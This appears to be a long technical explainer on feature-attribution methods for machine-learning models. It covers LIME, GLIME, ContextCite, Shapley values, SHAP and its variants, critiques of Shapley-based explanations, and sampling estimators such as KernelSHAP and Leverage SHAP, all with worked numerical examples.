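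Tan and colleagues trace the problem to the weights. In the version they analyse, LIME keeps each feature with a probability of one half, so most masks remove about half the features. With 20 features and LIME's default width for images, σ = 0.25, a mask that removes ten features has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a mask that removes only one has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only two masks in 100,000 remove one feature or none. A run with a few thousand masks will therefore usually contain only masks with negligible weights.

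LIME also penalizes large coefficients with the term λ·‖w‖². When the weights are this small, the penalty dominates and pushes all the scores towards zero. The ranking then depends on which masks happened to be closest to the original. With 2,048 masks, the surrogates had an R² of almost zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. A wider kernel made the results more stable, but as the three-word example shows, it also changes what the scores measure.

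GLIME avoids the tiny weights by building them into the sampling. Instead of drawing masks uniformly and then ignoring most of them, it keeps each feature with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

and gives all masks equal weight. At σ = 1, each feature stays with a probability of 73 percent. With unlimited samples the result is the same as LIME's. In tests on 100 ImageNet images, LIME's Jaccard index was still about 0.4 after more than 2,000 samples at the default width, while GLIME gave stable results with 200 to 400.

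Tan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of samples each method needs. The limit grows exponentially with the number of features for LIME but only as the fifth power for GLIME. Because these are upper limits, they don't prove that LIME really needs so many more samples. GLIME's stability at the default width is also less impressive than it seems, because by the formula above it would keep each feature with a probability above 99.9999 percent. Nearly every sample would then be the original image, so runs can agree simply because none of them changed anything. The results at larger widths are more convincing, and GLIME needed fewer samples than LIME there too.

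### One framework for LIME and SmoothGrad

GLIME is also a general framework. It chooses the surrogate's coefficients w to minimise

E[π(z′)·ℓ(f(z), g(z′))] + λ·R(w),

where ℓ measures the surrogate's error, R is a penalty, and the average covers randomly altered inputs. LIME uses random masks, the squared error and a penalty on large coefficients. SmoothGrad uses normally distributed noise, equal weights and no penalty. This works because the slope of the best linear fit to a function under such noise equals the function's average gradient. SmoothGrad could therefore be approximated without gradients, by fitting a linear model to the outputs for noisy copies. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, fits the same framework with different weights.

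Tan and colleagues recommend a version with normally distributed noise because its samples stay close to the original input and don't depend on a baseline. LIME's masked images are usually far from the original, by about 70 percent of the length of the original's pixel vector. But the noisy version measures how the output responds to small changes, while LIME measures how it responds when parts of the image are missing. A network may assign "dog" such a high probability that small changes have no effect, even though removing the dog would change the prediction.

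Ten participants in each of two experiments also rated explanations from 1 to 5. When the network's prediction was correct, they rated how well the explanation matched their intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 and LIME 2.96. When the prediction was wrong, they rated how well the explanation helped them understand the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 and LIME 2.33. The study was small, and an explanation that matches people's intuition may not reflect how the network made its prediction.

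### When stable scores are misleading

With enough samples, repeated runs of LIME give the same explanation, but that explanation may omit an important feature. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved this in *Explaining the Explainer* for the version of LIME used on tabular data. This version divides the values of each column into four bins with equal numbers of examples. For each feature, the surrogate receives only a 1 if the sampled value is in the same bin as the original value, or a 0 if it isn't.

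One test of LIME used the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that had no effect. With 10,000 samples and a kernel width of 1, the scores were about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and zero for the others. LIME found the right features and signs, but the sizes of the scores were misleading, since the two coefficients in the model have the same magnitude. At a width of 0.53, the score of x₂ disappeared.

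This happens because a feature's score compares the outputs inside its bin with those outside. Suppose a feature has a standard normal distribution and the input's value is 0.5, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67. The kernel gives more weight to samples near 0.5, and with a width of about 0.70, the weighted average of all samples is 0.34, the middle of the bin. The average value is then the same inside and outside the bin, so in a linear model the feature gets a score of zero, however large its coefficient.

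Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled way to choose the width and advised against relying much on the size of the coefficients. A user can at least repeat the explanation with several widths and check whether an important feature disappears. Their results suggest that randomness has little effect in small problems. For a linear model of Boston house prices with 13 features, 20 runs with 1,000 samples each all gave scores close to the theoretical ones.

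Tan and colleagues describe another remedy, DLIME, which replaces random samples with similar examples from the training data. Its results don't change between runs, but the examples may be too far from the input to describe the model's behaviour there. Another method keeps sampling until a statistical test indicates that the explanation is stable, which can take much longer. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) also cites versions of LIME adapted for graphs, survival models and time series.

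### Tracing a language model's answer to its context

Language models often answer questions about documents in their prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a surrogate to find the sentences that led the model to a particular statement. These sentences may not support the statement. If the model made the statement because it misread a sentence, ContextCite should identify that sentence, while a search for supporting evidence might find nothing.

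The method takes the context, the question and the model's original response, and has four steps:

1. Split the context into d sentences, and draw n random masks that keep each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. Delete the removed sentences and compute the probability p that the model would give the same response.
3. Convert p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear surrogate to the log odds with the lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients are the scores.

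Log odds suit a linear surrogate better than probabilities do, because effects that add up in log odds may not add up in probabilities. For example, if a response has a probability of 0.99 and each of two sentences adds 3 to its log odds, removing either one alone lowers the probability to 0.83, but removing both lowers it to 0.20.

The lasso reduces the number of masks needed because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 masks were enough for an accurate surrogate, whereas occlusion would need a run for every sentence.

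Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small models from 2024, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering and summarisation datasets. They removed the one, three or five sentences with the highest scores and measured how far the log probability of the response fell. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat occlusion and methods based on gradients, attention weights and similarity of meaning. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Using up to 256 masks improved ContextCite's results.

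ContextCite also predicted well how random deletions would change the response. This test favours it because its surrogate is trained on random deletions, but the test that removes the top sentences doesn't give it this advantage.

The scores also had practical uses. Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it received only the top-scoring sentences instead of the whole context. Its answers also improved when it tried again with only those sentences. In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time.

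A linear surrogate suits many of these tasks because separate sentences often contribute separate facts. The effects of words such as "not" and "bad" depend more on each other, so SPEX (Kang and colleagues, 2025) adds terms for combinations of features. ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed response. If a service doesn't provide it, the similarity measure of llmSHAP is an alternative.

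## Shapley values

LIME's scores for "not bad film" change with the kernel width, and the method doesn't determine which width is right. Shapley values have no such setting, because four conditions determine every score once the user has chosen a value function v.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, which studies players who can earn more together than alone. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley looked for a rule that uses the earnings of every possible group to assign each player one number, the payoff that player can expect from the game. Suppose the players join one at a time in random order, and each receives the change in the group's total earnings when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, called it a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition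 formed at random".

For a prediction, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S and i) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one other feature, and 1/3 for the set of both others. Every size of S has the same total weight, so a feature is as likely to join an empty set as a half-full one. The masks of LIME and RISE, by contrast, mostly keep about half the features.

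### The three-word example by hand

Three words can arrive in six orders. The table shows how much each word changes the output of the sentiment model when it arrives.

| Order | "not" | "bad" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| not, film, bad | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| film, not, bad | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| bad, not, film | +5 | −3 | 0 |
| bad, film, not | +5 | −3 | 0 |
| film, bad, not | +5 | −3 | 0 |
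| Average | 2 | 0 | 0 |

"Bad" gets zero because it is added before "not" in half the orders and after it in the other half, and its effects in the two cases cancel, as they did in the linear surrogate. A reader who sees only the scores cannot distinguish this zero from that of "film", which never has any effect.

The linear surrogate with equal weights gave the same three scores but predicted the wrong output for the full phrase. Shapley values start from v(none), which is 0 here, and add up to the correct output of 2. They are no better than the surrogate at predicting the model's other outputs. For "bad film" they add up to 0, while the model returns −3.

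### The four conditions

According to the article *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Shapley originally stated three axioms. Later authors usually split one of them in two, which gives these four conditions:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to v(all) − v(none). This is the completeness requirement.
- **Symmetry.** Two features receive the same score if adding either of them to any set without both has the same effect.
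- **Dummy.** A feature that never changes v receives zero.
- **Linearity.** If v is the sum of two other value functions, its scores are the sums of their scores. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so a user can explain each tree and average the scores.

The film review shows why only one list of scores meets all four conditions. We can write its table as the sum of three simpler ones. The first returns −1 whenever "not" is present, the second returns −3 whenever "bad" is present, and the third returns +6 only when both are. In the first two, the dummy condition gives the other words zero, and efficiency gives "not" −1 and "bad" −3. In the third, "film" gets zero, and symmetry requires "not" and "bad" to get 3 each. Linearity then requires adding the scores, so "not" gets −1 + 3 = 2 and "bad" gets −3 + 3 = 0. The same argument works for any table, because Shapley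 values always divide a joint effect equally among the features that produce it. *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations* (Morales, 2025) derives a similar formula for models whose features are independent and can take more than two values.

Linearity is the hardest condition to defend. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes a rule that meets the other three. The rule first assigns the dummy features their values, then divides the rest of the output equally among the other features. For the film review, it gives "not" and "bad" +1 each. The paper quotes a textbook that calls linearity mathematically convenient but harder to justify than the other conditions, since it is unclear what the sum of two unrelated games means.

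Game theorists have two replies. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the conditions need to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the original. A subgame is the original game restricted to some of its players. The three simple tables above are built this way, so no unrelated model is necessary. The other reply replaces linearity with the condition that a feature's score must not fall when a change to the model doesn't reduce the feature's effect on any set. The equal split violates this condition. If we add 10 to the output whenever "not" is present, the effects of "bad" remain −3 and +3, but its equal share rises from 1 to 6. Undoing the change lowers the share back to 1, even though the effects are still the same. The Shapley value of "bad" is zero in both cases.

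### SHAP

Statisticians had used Shapley values to divide the accuracy of a regression among its variables long before deep learning. Lundberg and Lee made them popular for explaining single predictions under the name SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. Among explanations that consist of a starting value plus one number per feature, such as those of LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP, they looked for one with three properties:

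- Local accuracy means that the starting value and the scores add up to the prediction.
- Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency is the condition that a feature's score must not fall when its effects stay the same or grow.

Their theorem states that only Shapley values have all three, so LIME and the other methods must sometimes violate local accuracy or consistency.

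The uniqueness theorem is correct only if symmetry is included as a separate condition. Lundberg and Lee omitted symmetry because they believed it followed from the other properties, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. A rule that always adds the features in the same order, and credits each with the change in output when it is added, has all three properties. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, this rule gives the whole output of 1 to the last feature, while the Shapley values are 1/3 each.

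Lundberg and Lee also tested whether Shapley values agree with human judgement. In one story, three men answered quiz questions, and the group earned $1 for each question its best player got right. The first man got five right, the second four and the third none. The Shapley values of the $5 are $3, $2 and $0. The second man gets $2 because he adds $4 if he joins before the first man and nothing if he joins after, and the two cases are equally likely. In another story, a patient's sickness score was 5 with a fever or a cough alone but 2 with both, which gives each symptom a Shapley value of 1. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the money and 30 to divide the sickness score, and the answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

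This shows that the rule matches intuitions about dividing credit in games with two or three players, but not that people understand a complex model better after seeing its Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether predictions were correct. They also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

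### Many Shapley values for one prediction

The four conditions determine the scores only after the user has chosen v. For the two sensors with readings (3, 2), a baseline of zero gives v = 3 for the first sensor alone, −2 for the second alone and 1 for both. There are only two orders, so each score is the average of two effects:

- first sensor: ½·(3 − 0) + ½·(1 − (−2)) = 3
- second sensor: ½·(−2 − 0) + ½·(1 − 3) = −2

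With conditional averages, v is 1.5 for the first sensor alone, 0 for the second alone and 1 for both:

- first sensor: ½·(1.5 − 0) + ½·(1 − 0) = 1.25
- second sensor: ½·(0 − 0) + ½·(1 − 1.5) = −0.25

These scores are closer to the signal, (1, 0), but the suppressor still gets some credit.

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that such differences make the uniqueness result meaningless as a justification for any particular method. They show that even the data used to estimate a conditional average can change the explanation completely. Suppose we average over only the examples that exactly match the input on the known readings, and no other example shares either reading. Either reading is then enough to identify the input, so v is 1 for each sensor alone and for both together. Each sensor scores ½, although the model treats them in opposite ways.

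| How v replaces missing readings | First sensor | Second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Baseline of 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Conditional average, known distribution | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Conditional average, exact matches only | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four rows contain correct Shapley values, and each row adds up to 1. The last case is realistic when features are continuous. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also had nonzero conditional scores. A tiny amount of noise in the data would have made the scores of all ten features identical. Averaging over similar patients instead of exact matches reduces this problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients must be.

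Conditional scores can also change in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, the model is 100x + y and the data consist of three equally common cases of (x, y): (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The score of y is about +16 for the input (1, 0) but about −8 for (1, 1), although the model's output rises with y. This happens because y = 0 occurs only together with x = 1, so observing y = 0 implies a high output. The explanation is accurate about the data but could convince a user that increasing y lowers the model's output.

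Sundararajan and Najmi recommend using a fixed baseline, a method they call Baseline Shapley. They prove that it is the only method that meets a longer list of conditions on the model itself, rather than on v. For example, changing a feature's unit, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its score. If the output never falls when a feature rises, the feature's score must not fall either. The user must still choose the baseline, which they consider an advantage. For a rejected loan applicant, a baseline with the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero, so all the credit goes to features that the applicant could change.

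Conditional scores also depend on which features are listed, as with body mass index in the health records. Kumar and colleagues point out that even adding an exact copy of a feature changes them. If a third sensor always shows the same reading as the second, the first sensor's conditional score falls from 1.25 to about 1.17. The second and third sensors get about −0.08 each, or −0.17 together, whereas the second alone got −0.25. If a model used a legally protected attribute that had a perfect proxy, two fairness audits could reach different numbers because only one listed the proxy.

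*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes a fix that gives up symmetry. The method averages only over orders that fit what the user knows about causes, such as those in which a cause comes before its effects. If the second sensor's reading causes the third's, the third gets zero and the second gets the whole −0.17. But when the permitted orders count equally, the first sensor's score stays at 1.17, because the second sensor comes before it in two of the three permitted orders. Kumar and colleagues see a more general limitation in the scores' dependence on how much the user knows about the causes.

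### DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and expected gradients

Exact Shapley values require v for every set of features, so researchers have looked for shortcuts that use a network's internals. DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, combines Shapley values with DeepLIFT:

1. Run the network on the input and on a reference input, usually the average of the data.
2. For each small component, such as one ReLU or one max-pooling step, compute the exact Shapley values of its inputs. This is easy because the component is simple.
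3. Divide each of these values by the difference between the actual and the reference value of that input. The result, called a multiplier, plays the role of a gradient.
4. Multiply the multipliers backward through the layers, as in the chain rule, and add up the paths that lead to the same feature.
5. Multiply the result for each feature by its difference from the reference.

The result equals the SHAP value if the features are independent and the network is linear, as the derivation assumes. A single ReLU can break this equality. Suppose the two-sensor model returns max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the reference is zero. The second sensor alone now gives 0 instead of −2, and the exact Shapley values are 2 and −1. DeepSHAP compares the ReLU only at the reference and at the actual input. The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the scores are 3 and −2, the same as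 without the ReLU.

DeepSHAP can also give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. In an analogy from Sundararajan and Najmi, one program computes x₁x₂x₃ by multiplying x₁ and x₂ first, and another multiplies x₂ and x₃ first. For the input (1, 1, 1), dividing the credit step by step gives (¼, ¼, ½) in the first program and (½, ¼, ¼) in the second. Both results violate symmetry, whereas the Shapley values of the whole function are ⅓ each.

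Integrated Gradients is related to a different extension of Shapley's idea. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) defines a value for games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. To apply this to a model, we can divide the change in each feature from the baseline to the input into m small steps and treat every step as a player. Adding the steps in random order usually moves all the features towards the input at about the same pace. As m grows, the path approaches the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows, and for a smooth function the scores approach its scores.

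The function (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, shows this convergence. The output is 216.

| Steps per feature | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley value) | 170 | 46 |
| 2 | 175 | 41 |
| 10 | 179 | 37 |
| infinitely many (Integrated Gradients) | 180 | 36 |

The Integrated Gradients scores have the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, which Sundararajan and Najmi find somewhat more principled for a function of a sum. For images with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients follows a straight path through darker versions of the whole picture, while Shapley values require mixtures of real and black pixels.

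Expected gradients removes the need to choose a single baseline. It averages Integrated Gradients over baselines x′ drawn from the training data:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ], with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

The position α on the line is random too, uniform between 0 and 1, so each sample needs only one gradient.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with the same baseline are equal if the model is a sum of terms, each of which is a function of one feature or a product of different features. Under the same condition, expected gradients equals the Shapley value with marginal averages, and if the features are also independent, it equals the conditional version too. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both divide x₁x₂ equally between the features. The term x₁²x₂ doesn't meet the condition, and Integrated Gradients gives x₁ two thirds of the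 output while the Shapley value gives it half. The model with the ReLU doesn't meet the condition either. The ReLU stays active along the whole line from zero to (3, 2), so Integrated Gradients returns (3, −2), the same as DeepSHAP.

### Credit and advice

Even an exact Shapley value can be a poor guide to what would change a prediction. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and average zero. Every feature receives the same score, whatever its value. For x₁x₂ at the input (10, 0.1), both features get 0.5, but adding 1 to the first raises the output by only 0.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 10. Equal credit is reasonable because neither feature affects the average output without the other, but it doesn't show someone who wants to raise the output that increasing the second feature would do more.

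A positive Shapley value can also suggest the wrong action. Suppose a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 and has variance 1. A person with x = 1 gets 2, the highest possible score. The average score is 0, so x has a Shapley value of +2. The person might conclude that a higher x would be better, but any change in x would lower the score. The Shapley value compares the person with the average, which may not be the comparison the person has in mind.

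Kumar and colleagues also draw on research showing that people prefer some causes over others when they explain an event. In one example, a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. If it has both, people prefer to cite the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary by itself. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing the credit among all three causes conflicts with this preference. The conflict is mild, because the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, which ranks the causes as people do. However, the values don't show which cause was necessary.

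### Irrelevant features with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if their values guarantee it, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value, that a relevant one can have a value of zero, and that both can happen in the same prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables, where all inputs and outputs are 0 or 1.

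A model with two binary features and numerical outputs shows the problem. It returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns 4 if x₂ = 0 and 0 if x₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees the output 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average outputs are as follows.

| Features known | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 |
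| both | 1 |

The Shapley value of x₁ is ½·(1 − 1.5) + ½·(1 − 0.5) = 0, and that of x₂ is ½·(0.5 − 1.5) + ½·(1 − 1) = −0.5. All the credit goes to x₂, even though x₁ guarantees the prediction. A fixed baseline doesn't necessarily help, since a baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of −1 for x₁ and −2 for x₂.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations, and suggests that this is because they count sets of features that should be excluded. In the example, x₂ gets its whole score from being added to the empty set, when x₁ is still unknown.

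One can reply that −0.5 is correct as a measure of how the expected output changes, because someone who knows nothing about the input and learns that x₂ = 1 should expect a lower output. Learning x₁ = 1 lowers the expected output in one order and raises it in the other, and the two effects cancel as they do for "bad". The mistake is to read the scores as a ranking of what guaranteed the prediction. Many users would probably do so, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* rightly warns that they may look for the cause of a prediction in the wrong place.

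Huang and Marques-Silva propose a different measure of importance that respects relevance, and expect it to be efficient to compute for some models, such as decision trees. Another fix keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function. Let v(S) be 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant feature to a set that doesn't guarantee the prediction never produces one that does, so irrelevant features get zero, and every relevant feature gets a positive score. In the example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

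This version no longer shows whether a feature raised or lowered the output. It is also hard to compute for a large network, because a guarantee must cover every possible value of the other features. Anchors avoids this difficulty by accepting a rule that holds for 95 percent of sampled inputs.

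## Estimating Shapley values from samples

Computing the Shapley values of "not bad film" required all eight rows of its table. The formula compares v with and without a feature for every set of the other features. With d features, each feature needs 2^(d−1) comparisons, which use all 2^d values of v. Changing any one of these values changes the scores, so we can't skip any in an exact computation unless we know something about the model in advance. For decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the tree structure to compute exact scores quickly. For other models, 14 features require 16,384 values, which is feasible, but 101 features require about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

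### Sampling orders

A Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate. The method, which *SVARM-IQ* (2024) traces to work by Castro and colleagues in 2009, has four steps:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start with no features, add them one at a time in that order, and compute v after each addition.
3. Record how much v changes when each feature arrives.
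4. Repeat for m orders and average the changes for each feature.

Each order needs d − 1 new values of v, because v(none) and v(all) are the same for every order. For a photograph with 40 patches, 100 orders take 3,902 evaluations, while computing the exact Shapley values takes about a trillion. The changes within an order always sum to v(all) − v(none), so the estimated scores do too, even after a single order.

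In the film review, the change due to "not" is −1 in half the orders and +5 in the other half, so its standard deviation is 3. With m independent orders, the standard error, or typical error of the estimate, is 3/√m. This is 0.3 with 100 orders and 0.03 with 10,000. Sampling is unnecessary for a table with eight rows, but the error shrinks at the same slow rate for large inputs.

Pairing each order with its reverse removes the error in this example. If "not" arrives before "bad" in one order, it arrives after "bad" in the reverse, so its contributions in every pair are −1 and +5. These average 2, and the contributions of "bad" average 0. A single pair uses only six of the table's eight rows.

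Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that one feature order and its reverse are enough to give the exact Shapley values if v contains no joint effect of more than two features. In each order, the later of two features receives their whole joint effect. Averaging over both orders therefore gives each feature half, as Shapley values do.

When three features interact, averaging the scores from an order and its reverse may not give the exact Shapley values. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the order 1, 2, 3 assigns the whole output to x₃, and its reverse assigns it to x₁. The average is (½, 0, ½), but the Shapley values are ⅓ each. Pairing still reduces the sampling error, with a standard error of 0.033 for 50 pairs, compared with 0.047 for 100 independent orders. If two different pairs give different scores, the model must contain an interaction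 among at least three features.

Stratified sampling, another way to reduce the error, groups a feature's changes to the output by how many features are already present, averages the changes within each group, and then averages over the groups. The software package presented in *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) includes this estimator. "Not" always changes the output by −1 when it arrives first and by +5 when it arrives last, so these two groups need only one draw each. When it arrives second, the change is −1 after "film" and +5 after "bad". If the other 98 of 100 draws go to this case, the standard error falls from 0.3 to 0.1. But the method needs a separate average for each feature in each group, so 40 patches require 1,600 averages.

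### KernelSHAP

Methods that average changes use each value of v for at most two features. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, uses every value for all features at once. Like LIME, it fits a linear surrogate, but it chooses the weights so that the coefficients are the Shapley values. It minimises

Σ w(S) · (v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ)², where the inner sum covers the features in S.

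The weight of a set S with s features is

w(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s)),

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. The formula divides by zero for the empty set and the full set, which amounts to an infinite weight. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the regression therefore treats these two as exact constraints: φ₀ = v(none), and φ₀ plus all the scores = v(all).

With three words, the other six sets all have a weight of 1/3. Write n, b and f for the scores of "not", "bad" and "film". The constraints are φ₀ = 0 and n + b + f = 2. The squared error for "not" alone is (n + 1)², because the model returns −1. For "bad film" it is (b + f + 3)², which equals (5 − n)² because b + f = 2 − n. After the same step for the other sets, the sum of squared errors is

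(n + 1)² + (n − 5)² + (b + 3)² + (b − 3)² + 2f².

The best n is 2, halfway between −1 and 5. The best b is 0, halfway between −3 and 3, and the best f is also 0. These are the Shapley values, and they satisfy the constraint.

The scores depend on the weights. If single words counted twice as much as pairs, the same regression would return about 1.67, −0.33 and 0.67, giving "film" a nonzero score although it never changes the output. Many sets of weights meet three of Shapley's four conditions. The second constraint guarantees efficiency, weights that depend only on the size of S give symmetry because they treat all features alike, and the solution of a least-squares problem is linear in v. Only the weights above, or a multiple of them, also give every dummy feature a score of zero.

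For larger inputs, the weights are largest for nearly empty and nearly full sets. With ten features, a set of one feature has 70 times the weight of a set of five.

Fitting the surrogate to all 2^d sets would save no computation, so KernelSHAP fits it to a sample of masks drawn with probabilities proportional to w(S). A small sample can give very inaccurate scores. If the sample for the film review contains only "not" alone and "bad" alone, the surrogate fits both outputs perfectly with scores of −1 and −3, and the constraint then forces the score for "film" to be +6.

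Pairing solves this problem too. For every mask, the paired version also runs the complement, which keeps exactly the features the mask removes. The complements here are "bad film" and "not film". With all four masks, the regression returns the exact scores 2, 0 and 0. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that the paired regression is exact for any v without joint effects of more than two features, if the masks are varied enough to determine a unique solution.

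Pairing also works well for models with larger joint effects, and until recently nobody could fully explain why. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that paired KernelSHAP returns exactly the same scores as a much larger regression that is fitted to the same masks and has a separate term for every pair of features. Paired KernelSHAP therefore accounts for all pairwise effects without estimating them. The result holds for any v, as long as there are enough masks to fit the larger regression.

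### Bias, variance and the number of samples

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repeated runs equals the true value. Order sampling is unbiased because every order is equally likely. KernelSHAP's status is less clear, because its solution depends on two averages that it estimates from the same masks. If z is a mask written as a list of ones and zeros, these are

A = average of z·zᵀ and b = average of z·(v(z) − v(none)).

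A records how often pairs of features appear together, and b records the model outputs that go with each feature. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, point out that A doesn't depend on the model, so one can calculate it exactly and estimate only b. They prove that the resulting estimator is unbiased.

They also found it much less accurate. The table shows the variance of the scores after 256 samples, averaged over 100 predictions from each of three datasets.

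| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased version | 0.0208 | 0.0125 | 0.2561 |
| Unbiased version, paired | 0.0068 | 0.0066 | 0.0062 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |

KernelSHAP's squared bias was zero to four decimal places on all three datasets. On these datasets and a fourth with genetic data, the unbiased version needed between about 24 and 1,270 times as many samples as KernelSHAP to reach the same accuracy. We can see why in a purely additive model, where any sufficiently varied sample of masks gives KernelSHAP the exact scores because the random errors in A and b cancel. The unbiased version uses the exact A, so the error in b remains.

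Mayer and Wüthrich later showed that KernelSHAP can't be called unbiased, because it sometimes has no well-defined estimate. This happens when a random sample contains too little variety for a unique solution, for instance if every draw is the same mask. In practice this matters little, since one can draw more masks until the solution is unique.

Pairing reduced the number of samples KernelSHAP needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, or about 9 on average. But in Covert and Lee's pseudocode, a mask and its complement count as one sample. If their comparison does the same, the number of evaluations of v fell by only about half that factor. Each evaluation of v can also require many runs of the network, such as 100 when v is a marginal average over 100 examples.

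Mayer and Wüthrich compared paired versions of KernelSHAP and order sampling, a comparison Covert and Lee did not make. In a simulation with ten features, KernelSHAP was more precise for the same number of evaluations of v. One pair of orders gave more precise scores than one pair of masks, but by their count it takes 20 evaluations rather than 2. The simulation used a single artificial value function, so it doesn't establish a general ranking.

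When a model adds up separate parts, order sampling keeps errors in one part from affecting the scores in another, whereas KernelSHAP can spread them over all features. In particular, a feature that never changes v gets exactly zero from every sampled order. In another example, the output was one function of the first two features plus a different function of the other three. A single pair of orders gave the first feature's exact score, −0.8153, while KernelSHAP with 100 paired samples gave −0.8593. The same pair of orders was far off for the third feature, at −1.55 instead of −1.11.

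The number of samples needed depends on the prediction. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard error falls below a chosen share, such as 1 percent, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The gap in the film review is 2, so the standard error of 3/√m must fall below 0.02, which takes about 22,500 independent orders. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so we can use an early estimate of the variance to predict roughly how long the calculation will take.

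### Leverage SHAP

Leverage SHAP, introduced in 2025, keeps KernelSHAP's regression but draws the masks differently. A mask's leverage measures how strongly its output can affect the fitted surrogate. Because a regression that misses masks with high leverage can be inaccurate, the method draws each mask with probability proportional to its leverage. For KernelSHAP's regression, this means choosing the number of kept features uniformly and then choosing a random set of that size. With 100 features, KernelSHAP draws sets of one feature about 10 percent of the time and sets of 50 only 0.4 percent of the time, while Leverage SHAP draws each size from 1 to 99 about 1 percent of the time. It then adjusts the weights in the regression so that the surrogate still approaches the Shapley values.

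The method also comes with a guarantee, which Fumagalli and colleagues restate. Let L be the surrogate's weighted squared error over all 2^d masks. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

L(estimated scores) ≤ (1 + ε) · L(exact Shapley values),

if the number of sampled masks is of the order d·log(d/δ) + d/(εδ). For fixed ε and δ, the required number grows only slightly faster than the number of features, instead of doubling with every feature.

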